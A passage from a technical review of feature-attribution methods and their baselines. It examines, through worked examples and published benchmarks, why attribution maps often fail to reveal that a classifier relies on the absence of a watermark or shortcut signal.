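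Chinese watermarks raised scores for several classes besides "carton" and consistently lowered them for others. Watermarks in the other scripts lowered scores much less, even though they had the same number of characters and font size, so covering part of the photograph can't explain the difference. For the classes whose scores fell, the absence of a Chinese watermark therefore counts as evidence in the sense used here. That absence may not always affect the prediction, because the scores of competing classes could fall too.

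Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested the coloured patches in ISIC, the skin image collection mentioned earlier. The patches appeared in 46% of the benign images they used and in none of the malignant ones. They trained a VGG16 network on these images, then pasted patches into 361 malignant images that were not in its training data. They excluded images where the patch would have covered part of the lesion.

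The patches caused a significant increase in the number of malignant lesions that the network classified as benign. Nauta and colleagues also replaced the patches in benign images with computer-generated skin, and found that the network's benign predictions partly depended on the patches. To check that the generated skin wasn't influencing the network, they used it to fill random areas of images that had no patch.

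Because Nauta and colleagues compared probabilities, the experiment can't show whether the classifier works like the suppression network or the default network described earlier.

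## Baselines drawn from data or chosen to be neutral

Real images have a big advantage over plain colours and noise as baselines because some of them contain the mark. If an auditor uses a watermarked X-ray from the specialist centre as the baseline for an unmarked one, the watermark fades out along the path from baseline to input, so the attribution includes the network's response to it. Real baselines are also the kind of image the network trained on, although the blends along the path, which superimpose two patients' ribs, are not.

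### Averaging over training images

Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduced in 2019, averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from a dataset D. The attribution to feature i is

aᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E is an average over two random choices. The first is the baseline x′, drawn from D, so a missing pixel has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. The second is α, the position on the path, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Averaging over α replaces the integral in integrated gradients. A program doesn't need to follow the whole path from each baseline, because it can draw one baseline and one position together, compute a single gradient, and repeat this a few hundred times. Completeness still holds, but the attributions now sum to the output at the input minus the average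 output over D.

In the earlier example s = b − m, suppose all the baselines are X-rays and a share p of them carry the mark. For an unmarked X-ray, the missing mark gets a credit of (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 against a marked baseline and 0 against an unmarked one, so its average credit is p. The body gets no credit because every baseline also contains a body. For a marked X-ray, the visible mark gets an average credit of −(1 − p).

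| Share of baselines with the mark | Unmarked X-ray: credit to the missing mark | Marked X-ray: credit to the visible mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two credits in each row differ by 1, which is how much the mark lowers the score. The share p only determines how that difference is split between the two kinds of image. The missing mark therefore gets no credit if an auditor draws her baselines only from the general hospital (p = 0), and full credit if she draws them only from the specialist centre (p = 1).

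The nine-pixel mark gets the same totals, because the credit for its absence is again p, the detector's average output over the baselines. The credit is also p for a mark with a dark gap, which the white baseline missed, because the baselines include real marks with gaps.

In practice, the sampled baselines may not include a rare mark. If 2% of images carry it and the auditor draws 50 baselines, there is a 36% chance that none of them has it. Drawing only one position on the path from each baseline makes a miss more likely. The nine-pixel detector is on only in the ninth of the path nearest the marked image, so only about one draw in 450 gives the mark any attribution. Even with 500 draws, there is a 33% chance that the missing mark gets exactly zero.

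### A mark that can appear anywhere

So far the mark has always been in the same corner. Now suppose it can appear in any of N places with equal probability, and that the network responds to it equally in all of them:

s = b − (m₁ + … + m_N)

Each image has at most one mark, so a given place contains it in a fraction p/N of the baselines. For an unmarked X-ray, each place gets a credit of p/N, which is 0.005 when p = 0.5 and N = 100. The credits still sum to 0.5, so they account for all of the network's reliance on the missing mark. But they are spread evenly over the whole image, and each is so small that an auditor could easily dismiss them as noise.

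A mark that is present stands out much more on the map than a missing one. In the same network it gets −(1 − 0.005) = −0.995, which is about 200 times as large in magnitude as the credit each place gets when the mark is missing. If a feature of the unmarked X-ray, such as a rib, gets a credit of 0.5 and the map's brightness is scaled to that, each of the 100 places appears at 1% brightness. Random sampling also makes this faint credit uneven, because with 500 baselines, about eight of the 100 places will have no baseline with a mark there.

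A data baseline can in principle reveal that a model relies on an object's absence, but this reliance may not be visible on the attribution map. Credit for a visible object can go entirely to the pixels it occupies, while credit for an absent object is spread over every place it might have been. An auditor could recover the total by adding up the credit over those places, but only if she knew which ones to include.

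### Absent words in SHAP

SHAP works in a similar way when it uses a background dataset. To treat a table entry as missing, the SHAP software fills it with values from the background rows and averages the model's output. For a linear model with independent features, the documentation from SHAP gives the result as

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where βᵢ is the model's weight for feature i and E[xᵢ] is the feature's average in the background data. If a feature is 1 when a mark is present and 0 when it isn't, and its weight is −1, its absence gets −1 × (0 − p) = p, as with expected gradients.

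*Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, shows this with film reviews. The model is linear, and each word has its own column, with a value of zero if the word isn't in the review. In the explanation of the first review, "bad = 0" is among the influential features, and the tutorial notes that absent words are often as important as present ones. As an invented example, suppose "bad" has a weight of −10 towards a positive verdict and an average value of 0.02. Its absence from a review then contributes −10 × (0 − 0.02) = 0.2 towards a positive verdict.

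The missing word is easy to find here because it has its own column, so N is 1. A language model that reads a review as a sequence of tokens has no column for "bad". The word could have appeared at almost any position, so its absence has no fixed location, like the absence of a movable watermark.

Rare categories can also disappear from the background data. By default, the software uses at most 100 background rows. If 2% of the rows contain a category, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, and then the category's absence gets no credit. For images, the software usually blocks out groups of pixels instead of filling them in from other images, which has the same problems as a hand-set baseline.

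### Neutral predictions

With expected gradients, the auditor has to choose a dataset instead of a single baseline image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether this only postpones the problem. Some researchers have therefore looked for a rule for choosing the baseline, such as requiring that the model's prediction on it be neutral.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, set three conditions for the baseline of a two-class classifier. It should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 50%. It should also resemble the training data and be the boundary point closest to the input. Their search algorithm starts from an example and steps towards a random example of whichever class currently has the lower probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches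 50%. The user collects many boundary points this way and picks the one closest to the input.

Morasso and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, including 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative. On data with two features, their algorithm found the same boundary as an exact method. With the closest boundary point as the baseline, all the attributions were positive, while a more distant baseline produced both positive and negative ones. They take the all-positive result as evidence that the attributions are reliable, because the path from a distant baseline can cross the boundary several times.

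But the positive signs follow from the choice of baseline. The shortest line from the boundary to the input runs in the direction of the gradient g at the boundary, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ = c × gᵢ for some positive c. If the gradient stays the same along the path, feature i gets c × gᵢ², which can't be negative. Such a map therefore can't show that a feature counted against the prediction.

The closest neutral baseline may or may not contain the mark. In the example s = b − m, suppose the neutral score is 0.5. For the unmarked X-ray (1, 0), the closest neutral point is then (0.75, 0.25), which has a slightly faded body and a quarter of a mark. The body and the missing mark each get an attribution of 0.25.

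With the nine-pixel mark, a quarter of a mark has no effect on the detector, so the closest neutral point is a half-faded body with no mark, and the body gets all the credit. This point fails the condition that a baseline should resemble real data, because real X-rays don't show half-faded bodies. With a full body, the score is neutral when the nine pixels are at about 94% brightness, and the missing mark then gets all the credit, which is 0.5.

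A real network can reach a neutral score in more ways. If it also uses the lungs, an X-ray with cloudier lungs and an empty corner could score as neutral, and the lungs would then get the credit. The search algorithm might still produce a baseline with the mark, because it steps from a healthy X-ray towards ill ones, which carry the mark. But a neutral score alone doesn't guarantee that the baseline has one.

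### Average images and average predictions

The average of all the training images looks like a natural neutral baseline. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, points out that the model's prediction for the average input need not equal its average prediction:

f(E[X]) ≠ E[f(X)]

This is correct, and the difference can be large, as the nine-pixel mark shows. If half the X-rays carry the mark, its pixels have a value of 0.5 in the average image. That is too dark to turn the detector on, so the average image scores 1. But half the real images score 1 and the other half 0, so the average score is 0.5. With the average image as the baseline, the missing mark gets no credit. Expected gradients, which averages the attributions instead of the images, gives it 0.5.

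Hentschel instead builds the background data for SHAP from real observations whose predictions are close to the average prediction. This avoids artificial baselines, and because the selection involves no random sampling, repeated analyses give the same answer. He illustrates the method with a synthetic regression problem and handwritten digits.

For the watermark network, however, this selection could remove the marked images, which matter most. Suppose 2% of the X-rays carry the mark. Marked X-rays score 0 and unmarked ones score 1, so the average, which counts as neutral, is 0.98. A background of the most neutral images would contain only unmarked X-rays, which are 0.02 from neutral, and the missing mark would get an attribution of 0 instead of 0.02. In a real network, a few marked images might have neutral scores because other features compensate for the mark. But the more strongly a rare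 mark affects the prediction, the more likely this selection is to exclude images that carry it.

### A healthy version of the same patient

Geiger and colleagues argue that a baseline in medicine needs more than a neutral output. They call the requirement that its score for the class be near zero "basic missingness", and propose a stricter standard, "semantic missingness", which also requires the baseline to be a plausible medical image and close to the input. For a patient with a disease, such a baseline would be an image of the same patient without the disease.

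They generated these images in two ways. One used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They adjusted the code until the classifier labelled the reconstruction healthy. The other used a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering the result towards healthy images, without using the classifier.

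The table shows how much of the attribution fell outside the annotated area of disease; lower is better. Manometry is the oesophageal pressure recording mentioned earlier, in which low values can indicate disease.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 random training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 healthy training images | 82% | 92% | 74% |
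| Healthy version from the VAE | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version from the diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The generated baselines did best overall, though the blurred copy came close on chest X-rays. Subtracting the healthy version from the input did much worse, with 87% to 97% of the difference outside the annotated area. Integrated gradients helps because it gives little weight to differences that don't affect the classifier's output. Even with the best baseline, most of the attribution fell outside the area of disease.

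This measure assumes that the classifier uses the disease. A correct map of the watermark network would highlight the corner and score terribly. Geiger and colleagues found a hint of this problem when they deleted all the attribution outside the annotated area and ran ablation tests on the resulting map. The map should have done well if only the disease mattered to the classifier, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. They suggest that the classifier may use information from outside the area, or that the altered images may be too unfamiliar. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

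They also give a theoretical argument. A perfect counterfactual baseline CF* differs from the input only in the features that cause the prediction, so integrated gradients gives zero credit to everything else. For any other baseline x′, they prove that

‖a(x′) − a(CF*)‖ ≤ C × ‖x′ − CF*‖

where a(x′) is the attribution map with baseline x′, ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, and C depends on the network and the input. The closer a baseline is to the perfect one, the smaller the largest possible error in the map. In AttributionLab, a set of test networks built by hand, the true baseline is known by construction, but for most trained networks nobody can measure this distance.

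The limit on the error is a poor guide to the quality of a baseline when the missing feature is a small mark. If a network uses only the watermark, the perfect baseline for an unmarked X-ray is the same X-ray with the mark added. For a mark of nine white pixels in a black corner, the unmarked X-ray is √9 = 3 away from that baseline. Another patient's marked X-ray, with 512 by 512 pixels that each differ by 0.1, is about 51 away. Yet the unmarked X-ray, used as its own baseline, gives a completely dark map, while the other patient's X-ray gives the missing mark full credit.

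Geiger and colleagues evaluated images of patients with a disease, with a generated healthy version of each image as the baseline. If the original image carries a watermark, the healthy version may well lack it, and the watermark then receives attribution. To explain why an unmarked X-ray is classified as healthy, the auditor would need the reverse, an ill version of the same patient. A generator trained on the two hospitals' images might add the watermark, because nearly all the ill patients in its training data have one. But a watermark isn't a symptom, so the better the generator is at changing only the disease, the less likely it is to add the watermark and expose the shortcut.

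### What attributions alone can't settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies whatever the baseline. They consider someone who looks only at a feature's attribution and has to decide between two possibilities about the model, such as whether the output does or doesn't change when that feature changes within a certain range. The theorem has three main conditions:

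- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline values. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
- Some of the baseline values lie outside the range that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way within the range and follow various straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks are rich enough.

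Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing. A rule's worst-case rate of correct answers when the first possibility is true and its worst-case rate when the second is true add up to at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves (0.5 + 0.5).

The proof constructs two models that behave differently within the range but get the same attribution. In an invented example, a corner pixel has a value of 0.2, and the auditor asks whether the score changes as the pixel varies between 0.1 and 0.3. The table gives two networks' scores, which change linearly between the values shown.

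| Pixel value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Network A ignores the pixel, while network B depends on it strongly. Suppose the pixel is black in half the baselines and white in the other half. The average baseline score is 1 for both networks, and the input also scores 1. By completeness, the pixel gets an attribution of 0 in both.

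Using more baselines doesn't solve the problem. If the baselines cover all values from 0 to 1 evenly, B's average score is 0.7 and the pixel gets 0.3, which distinguishes B from A. But a third network could match B up to 0.3 and then rise to about 1.36 at white, and its pixel would get 0 again. Averaging over baselines still gives only one number per feature, and a flexible network can behave in almost any way near the input and still produce that number. The theorem therefore covers expected gradients and SHAP with any background data that meet the second condition.

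This result describes the worst case, and attributions could be more reliable for a network trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the attributions how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image tests changed only one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about whole watermarks.

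The theorem also doesn't apply when its second condition fails. Suppose the auditor asks what happens when the full mark appears, and her baseline is the same X-ray with that mark added. No baseline value then lies outside the range in question, and completeness guarantees that the attributions to the mark's pixels sum to exactly the difference between the model's scores for the two X-rays.

### Querying the model directly

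She could also get that difference by running the network on both images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query, and they calculate how many are needed when nobody knows which change to try. Their test changes the features at random n times and reports a dependence if the output ever moves by more than a threshold ε. It never raises a false alarm. For a single feature that can change by up to δ, it detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

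1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L limits how steeply the output can change. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five evaluations give a 92% chance of detection.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten watermark pixels and the same percentages, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. A real watermark may cover hundreds of pixels, which makes a blind search infeasible.

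Searching with candidate marks takes much less computation, because the auditor no longer has to discover the shape pixel by pixel. With the same 20,000 evaluations, she could try 200 marks cut from other X-rays in 100 places each.

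## Tests with planted marks: images that carry the mark and images that lack it

Before relying on attribution maps to find a missing mark, an auditor can test the method on a network known to use one. In a planted test, researchers add a mark to the training data, so they know in advance what the network relies on. Scoring the maps is fairly simple for images that carry the mark, because a correct map should highlight it. For images that lack it, researchers disagree about what a correct map looks like, and some tests leave these images out of the main score.

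### Forcing a network to use the mark

Adding a watermark to one class doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, because the original objects may be enough to classify the images. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and other researchers trained a network on images of dogs and birds, with a different background for each animal. The network could classify images by the background alone, so they concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. High accuracy on the background therefore didn't show which of the two the network used when both were visible.

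Their own test avoids this problem with label reassignment, which weakens the link between the original image and its label. With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the limit is 50%.

Zhou and colleagues then add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive and leave the others unchanged. A network that uses the watermark can now reach 100% accuracy, while one that ignores it can beat 50% only by luck. On a test set of 200 images, a network that ignores the watermark has less than a one in 10⁴³ chance of reaching 95%.

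High accuracy proves that the network uses the mark, but its score may also depend on other features. In the earlier example, s = b − m, if every image shows a body, unmarked images score 1 and marked ones score 0. The network is then perfectly accurate, yet the body still contributes to the score. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would put 0% of its attribution on the mark in unmarked images and 50% in marked ones, ignoring signs. Zhou and colleagues would count this as a failure. They expect close to 100% in both cases because a feature unrelated to the label can't improve accuracy. That is a reasonable definition of importance, but it differs from the one behind a black baseline.

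### The joint effective region

To score a map, researchers need to know which pixels should receive attribution. If they accept only the pixels that the watermark changed, an unmarked image has no correct pixels, so any attribution to its empty corner would count as an error.

Zhou and colleagues solve this with the joint effective region. They define the effective region of a change mₗ on an image x as the set of features it alters:

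φₗ(x) = {i : [q(mₗ, x)]ᵢ ≠ xᵢ}

where q(mₗ, x) is the image after the change. The joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the changes in the dataset, including those made only to other classes. For the watermark, it is the same corner whether or not the image at hand has the mark.

The joint region matters in their example, where positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. If a network checks only the top edge, a correct map of a negative image puts all its attribution there. A test that counts only attribution on the bottom edge, where this image has its watermark, would score the map 0%. The joint effective region covers both edges, so the map scores 100%.

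However, the joint region makes the test less precise. In the same example, a map that highlighted only the bottom watermark would also get 100%, even though the network ignores that watermark. The region can also be so large that the score means little. If a mark could appear anywhere in the image, the joint region would be the whole image and every map would get full credit.

The region has to contain everything that reveals the mark. In the earlier test with dogs and birds, the researchers cut the animals out of one picture and pasted them into another. Zhou and colleagues point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still reveals that there was a dog, so attribution to the outline doesn't show whether the network used the animal or the background.

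### What the bird test found

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues took four pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and collected 1,200 photographs of each species. They trained 100 networks with the ResNet-34 architecture, starting from random weights. Each network got a random pair of species, labels reassigned with r = 0.5, and one of five changes to the positive class:

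- a blur around the edges of the photograph
- a darker centre
- shifted colours in a vertical stripe
- random pixels in a vertical stripe
- a watermark reading "IMG" and four random digits

The watermark appeared at a random place inside a rectangle, and the joint effective region was the whole rectangle.

About 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. For these, Zhou and colleagues computed maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM (which uses the activations of a late layer), LIME and SHAP. They then measured the share of the attribution inside the joint effective region:

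share = Σ |aᵢ| over the region / Σ |aᵢ| over the whole image

A random map gets a share equal to the region's size, so a large region makes a high score easier to get. To allow for this, the last column of the table gives the gain over a random map as a percentage of the largest possible gain. For SHAP, this is (69 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 48%.

| Method | Change | Size of region | Share of attribution | Gain over a random map |
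|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | all five | 40% | 69% | 48% |
| SHAP | watermark | 31% | 82% | 74% |
| SHAP | blur | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| Average of all methods | watermark | 31% | 56% | 36% |
| Average of all methods | blur | 36% | 45% | 14% |

No method came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best and LIME did worst, with an average share of 49%. Even SHAP was only slightly better than a random map at detecting the blur, although the networks relied on the blur as heavily as on the watermark.

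On average, 59% of the attribution fell in the region for images with the change and 56% for images without it. This gap is small, but none of the five methods used a fixed black baseline, which would give a missing mark no credit. For SHAP, Zhou and colleagues used the whole test set as background data, and about half of those images carried the change. This version of SHAP works like expected gradients, so in the example s = b − m it would put 100% of the attribution on the mark, whether present or missing. This probably helps to explain why SHAP did best.

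The average also combines different kinds of absence. A photograph without the blur shows sharp detail around its edges, and one without the darkening has a brighter centre, so in both cases the network could use something visible. A missing watermark is closer to a pure absence. In the version of the paper published in 2022, Zhou and colleagues limit the claim to watermarks, saying that the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. They plot the results for images with and without the watermark but don't give separate averages.

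### Two explanations for the gap

Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons why a missing mark gets less attribution. One is that the network detects the watermark as an object and predicts the negative class by default when it detects none. The other is that methods such as LIME blank out parts of the image, which can easily hide a watermark but hardly create one.

If the network has a default answer, like the default network described at the start, a map of the raw score for the negative class should leave the region dark. The low share would then reflect the choice of score, not an error in the map. If instead the method can't create a watermark, the map would not show the effect of its absence even if the score depends strongly on it. Pasting the watermark into an unmarked image and reading both raw scores would show which explanation is right, though both could be partly true.

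Two further experiments suggest that the plain gradient behaves differently on marked and unmarked images. In one, Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of the changes, for instance by using watermark font sizes from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP generally gave more attribution to more visible changes, while LIME and Grad-CAM stayed roughly constant. The gradient's results diverged depending on whether the change was present.

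In the other, they varied r from 0.5 to 1, which made the original photographs increasingly useful. To predict how much credit the mark should get, they treated the mark and the rest of the image as two players and used Shapley values to divide the accuracy between them. Suppose r = 0.8. Accuracy is 50% with neither, at most 80% with the rest of the image alone, and 100% with the mark, whether or not the rest is available. The mark contributes 50 points if it is added first and at least 20 if it is added second, an average of at least 35. It should therefore get at least 70% of the credit for the 50-point total gain. In general, the mark's minimum share for a perfect network is 1.5 − r.

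For watermarks, the plain gradient stayed close to the predicted range only on images that had the watermark. A method can therefore pass such a test on one class and fail it on another.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews, but with a visible mark in both classes. They changed all the articles to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Even so, the model's attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions, gave these words only 8.6% of the total, close to their 7.9% share of all words.

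### An answer key without missing boxes

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested ten attribution methods on entirely artificial images. Images in their benchmark, SMERF, are 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of these can be missing, so there are 12 combinations. They wrote seven labelling rules, trained networks on each, and checked that the networks classified at least 90% of new images correctly for every combination.

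Several of the rules depend on a box being missing. The table shows examples, with the objects the answer key lists as relevant. The key also lists objects a map should avoid, and neither list ever includes a missing box.

| Part of the rule | Relevant objects in the key | Combinations affected |
|---|---|---|
| No large box: label 0 | none | 6 of 12 |
| At least one box missing: label 0 | none | 9 of 12 |
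| Small box but no large box: label 0 | small box | 3 of 10 |
| No small box: the letter decides | letter | 4 of 10 |
| Neither box: label 0 | none | 3 of 10 |
| Large box but no small box: label 1 | large box | 3 of 10 |

Together, the seven rules cover 72 labelled combinations. In 41 of them, the part of the rule that sets the label refers to a missing box. The key lists no relevant object for 21 of these and only visible objects for the other 20.

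Kim and colleagues' main score excludes absence in two ways. It measures the share of attribution on the relevant objects, and they don't compute it when the relevant object is absent. If the label is 0 because there is no large box, they score neither a map that highlights where the box could have been nor a map that misses this evidence.

When the key lists a visible object instead, a map can lose points for showing the absence. Suppose an image has the small box but not the large one, and adding the large box would change the label from 0 to 1. A map that gives 40% of its attribution to the small box and 60% to places where the large box could have been scores 0.4. Kim and colleagues require more than 0.5, so the map fails. A map that gives all its attribution to the small box scores 1, even though it doesn't show that the large box's absence matters.

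The black background also favours some methods. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so the background matches the usual baseline of zeros, and both integrated gradients with this baseline and gradient times input assign it zero attribution. If an image contains only the large box, all their attribution falls on that box, regardless of how the network uses the rest of the image. Plain gradients can spread over the whole image, of which the large box covers 2.4%.

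Kim and colleagues chose the black background partly because they expected it to make the task easier for the methods. When they replaced it with photographs of baseball stadiums, the methods performed worse. On the black background, most methods averaged above 0.5 when a single object determined the label, but the averages mostly fell below 0.5 for rules that combined objects.

The label of one of the hardest images also depends on a missing box. Under one rule, an image with the large box but no small box has the label 0, and adding the small box changes the label to 1. Under this rule, 13 of the 15 method versions tested scored lowest on the image with the large box and the letter B. Most of them focused on the letter, which doesn't affect the label when the large box is present. This result doesn't prove that the missing box caused the errors, because the letter could also have distracted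 the methods.

### Explaining a flawed network on unmarked images

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to simulate the situation of an auditor who has only unmarked images. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of a single class. The networks estimated a child's bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

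To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the class with the signal. They called a network spurious if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% moved for each of the signals. This insertion test shows that the predictions for unmarked images depend on the signal being absent. The test records only the predicted class, so it can't distinguish a suppressed score from a default answer.

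They then used a measure of visual similarity to compare attribution maps. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for integrated gradients with a baseline that is usually an all-black image.

| Task | Signal | Marked images: spurious network and correct map | Unmarked images: spurious and normal networks | Marked images: spurious and normal networks |
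|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | tag | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Knee | tag | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Dog breeds | tag | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Bone age | blur | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Knee | blur | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Dog breeds | blur | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

When the tag was visible, the maps partly matched the correct one, which highlights only the tag. For the blur, they barely did.

The fourth column is meant to show whether an auditor would notice a problem without seeing the signal. A high value means the spurious network's maps look just like a normal network's. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reliably reveal an unknown signal, but the values for integrated gradients are low, so those maps do seem to differ from a normal network's.

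The low values, such as 0.35, are hard to interpret without comparing two normal networks trained from different random starts, whose maps might also differ. The auditor also has no normal network to compare with, and she couldn't infer from a difference somewhere on the hand that a tag was missing. With a black baseline, the tag's absence can't receive any attribution. The result is clearer for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive signals. Its maps for unmarked images had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 in the tag experiments, so they looked much the same whether or not the network relied on the tag.

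Marked images can also mislead an auditor, because a visible mark can receive attribution even when the network ignores it. On images with the tag, the maps of normal networks resembled the map that highlights only the tag, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81 across all methods.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network. Among people who hadn't been warned about spurious signals, the median rating for a spurious network was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps lowered their confidence but didn't lead them to reject the network. After a warning, the median with the maps was still 3. Only people who saw scores for named concepts, including the planted signal, clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2.

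They advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with that signal. This helps only auditors who already suspect a particular signal and want to confirm it.

### Newer tests that score absence separately

The clearest recent examples come from chemistry, where a rule such as "contains boron" divides molecules into those with a pattern and those without. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) used 50,000 real molecules and seven such rules. They trained graph neural networks, which pass information along the bonds between atoms, and scored the attribution maps separately for molecules with and without the pattern.

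When the pattern is present, the score measures how often a map ranks the atoms in the pattern above the others. A random ranking gets 0.5. When the pattern is absent, no atom should stand out. The test finds the range of the middle half of the attribution scores and fails the map if any atom's score lies more than 1.5 times that range beyond either end. The table gives averages over the tasks for the most accurate type of network.

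| Method | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The two columns use different measures, so 0.85 and 0.39 aren't directly comparable. But 0.39 is low, because the molecules have about 35 atoms on average, and at that size a map of random, normally distributed numbers would pass roughly 70 to 80% of the time. Integrated gradients therefore made particular atoms stand out more often than random numbers would. SubgraphX, which searches for influential groups of atoms, and PGMExplainer, which fits a statistical model to the network's predictions, did much better on molecules without the pattern.

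Proszewska and colleagues conclude that methods based on sensitivity have trouble representing absence. But a good score on these molecules doesn't show that a method can represent it, because a map of zeros passes, and so does one that gives every atom a score of 4.5. They defend passing such maps by pointing out that a network might check all the atoms equally to establish that boron is missing. That is consistent with the joint effective region, since boron could have been almost anywhere in the molecule. But a map from a network that checks nothing and outputs "no boron" by default would also pass.

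Some of the peaks that the test counts as errors may also correctly mark atoms that contribute to the score. If certain carbon atoms supply the positive potential for "no boron", removing them would lower that score, so a comparison with an empty baseline should credit them.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result from a similar test. The benchmark used networks with hand-set weights, and nearly every method tested on molecules without the pattern scored perfectly. These networks output 0 both for such molecules and for the zero baseline, so there is no difference to explain and an empty map passes. The good scores come mostly from how the networks represent "no pattern", and they don't carry over to trained networks that give a high score to an absence.

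Another planted test requires explanations to include what is missing. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) uses artificial networks of points and lines to which researchers attach a house shape, a ring of five points, both or neither. These are the four classes, so a correct explanation of the class "house only" has to include the absence of the ring as well as the presence of the house. The method being tested produces logical rules, which can express "house and no ring" without choosing a place for the ring.

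### Three possible answers for an unmarked image

Researchers have three views of what a correct map should highlight when a network relies on a missing mark: the place where the mark could be, nothing, or the visible features that supply the score. For the unmarked X-ray with s = b − m, each is the correct attribution for a different baseline.

| What the map highlights | Baseline | Credit to the body | Credit to the missing mark |
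|---|---|---|---|
| The place where the mark could be | the same X-ray with the mark | 0 | 1 |
| No place at all | another unmarked X-ray | 0 | 0 |
| The visible features that supply the score | an empty image | 1 | 0 |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a map should compare an X-ray with. The first row explains why this X-ray scores higher than a marked one, the second shows that it scores the same as other unmarked X-rays, and the third explains why it scores higher than an empty image.

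The first answer is the most useful for finding a shortcut, because it points the auditor to the corner. But she could misread a corner that is bright on the map and empty in the image, and think that the network relies on the blackness or that the map is wrong. Hesse and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they trained a small network to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. A counterfactual method, which looks for the change that would switch the prediction, correctly picked out the green pixel but didn't show whether its presence or its absence mattered. Scores based on absolute values, like the share that Zhou and colleagues use, have the same problem.

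Highlighting nothing avoids assigning a location to a missing mark. This is sensible when the mark could have been anywhere, and it keeps chemists from reading meaning into random fragments of a molecule. But the map is identical to one for a network that ignores the mark, so the auditor can't use it to rule out a shortcut.

The third answer correctly identifies what makes up the score, and it matters if the positive potential could fail, as it would here for an empty image. For the watermark network, however, an auditor using this answer would look at the ribs and lungs, where she would hope to see attribution in a sound network.

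### Rehearsing on a planted network

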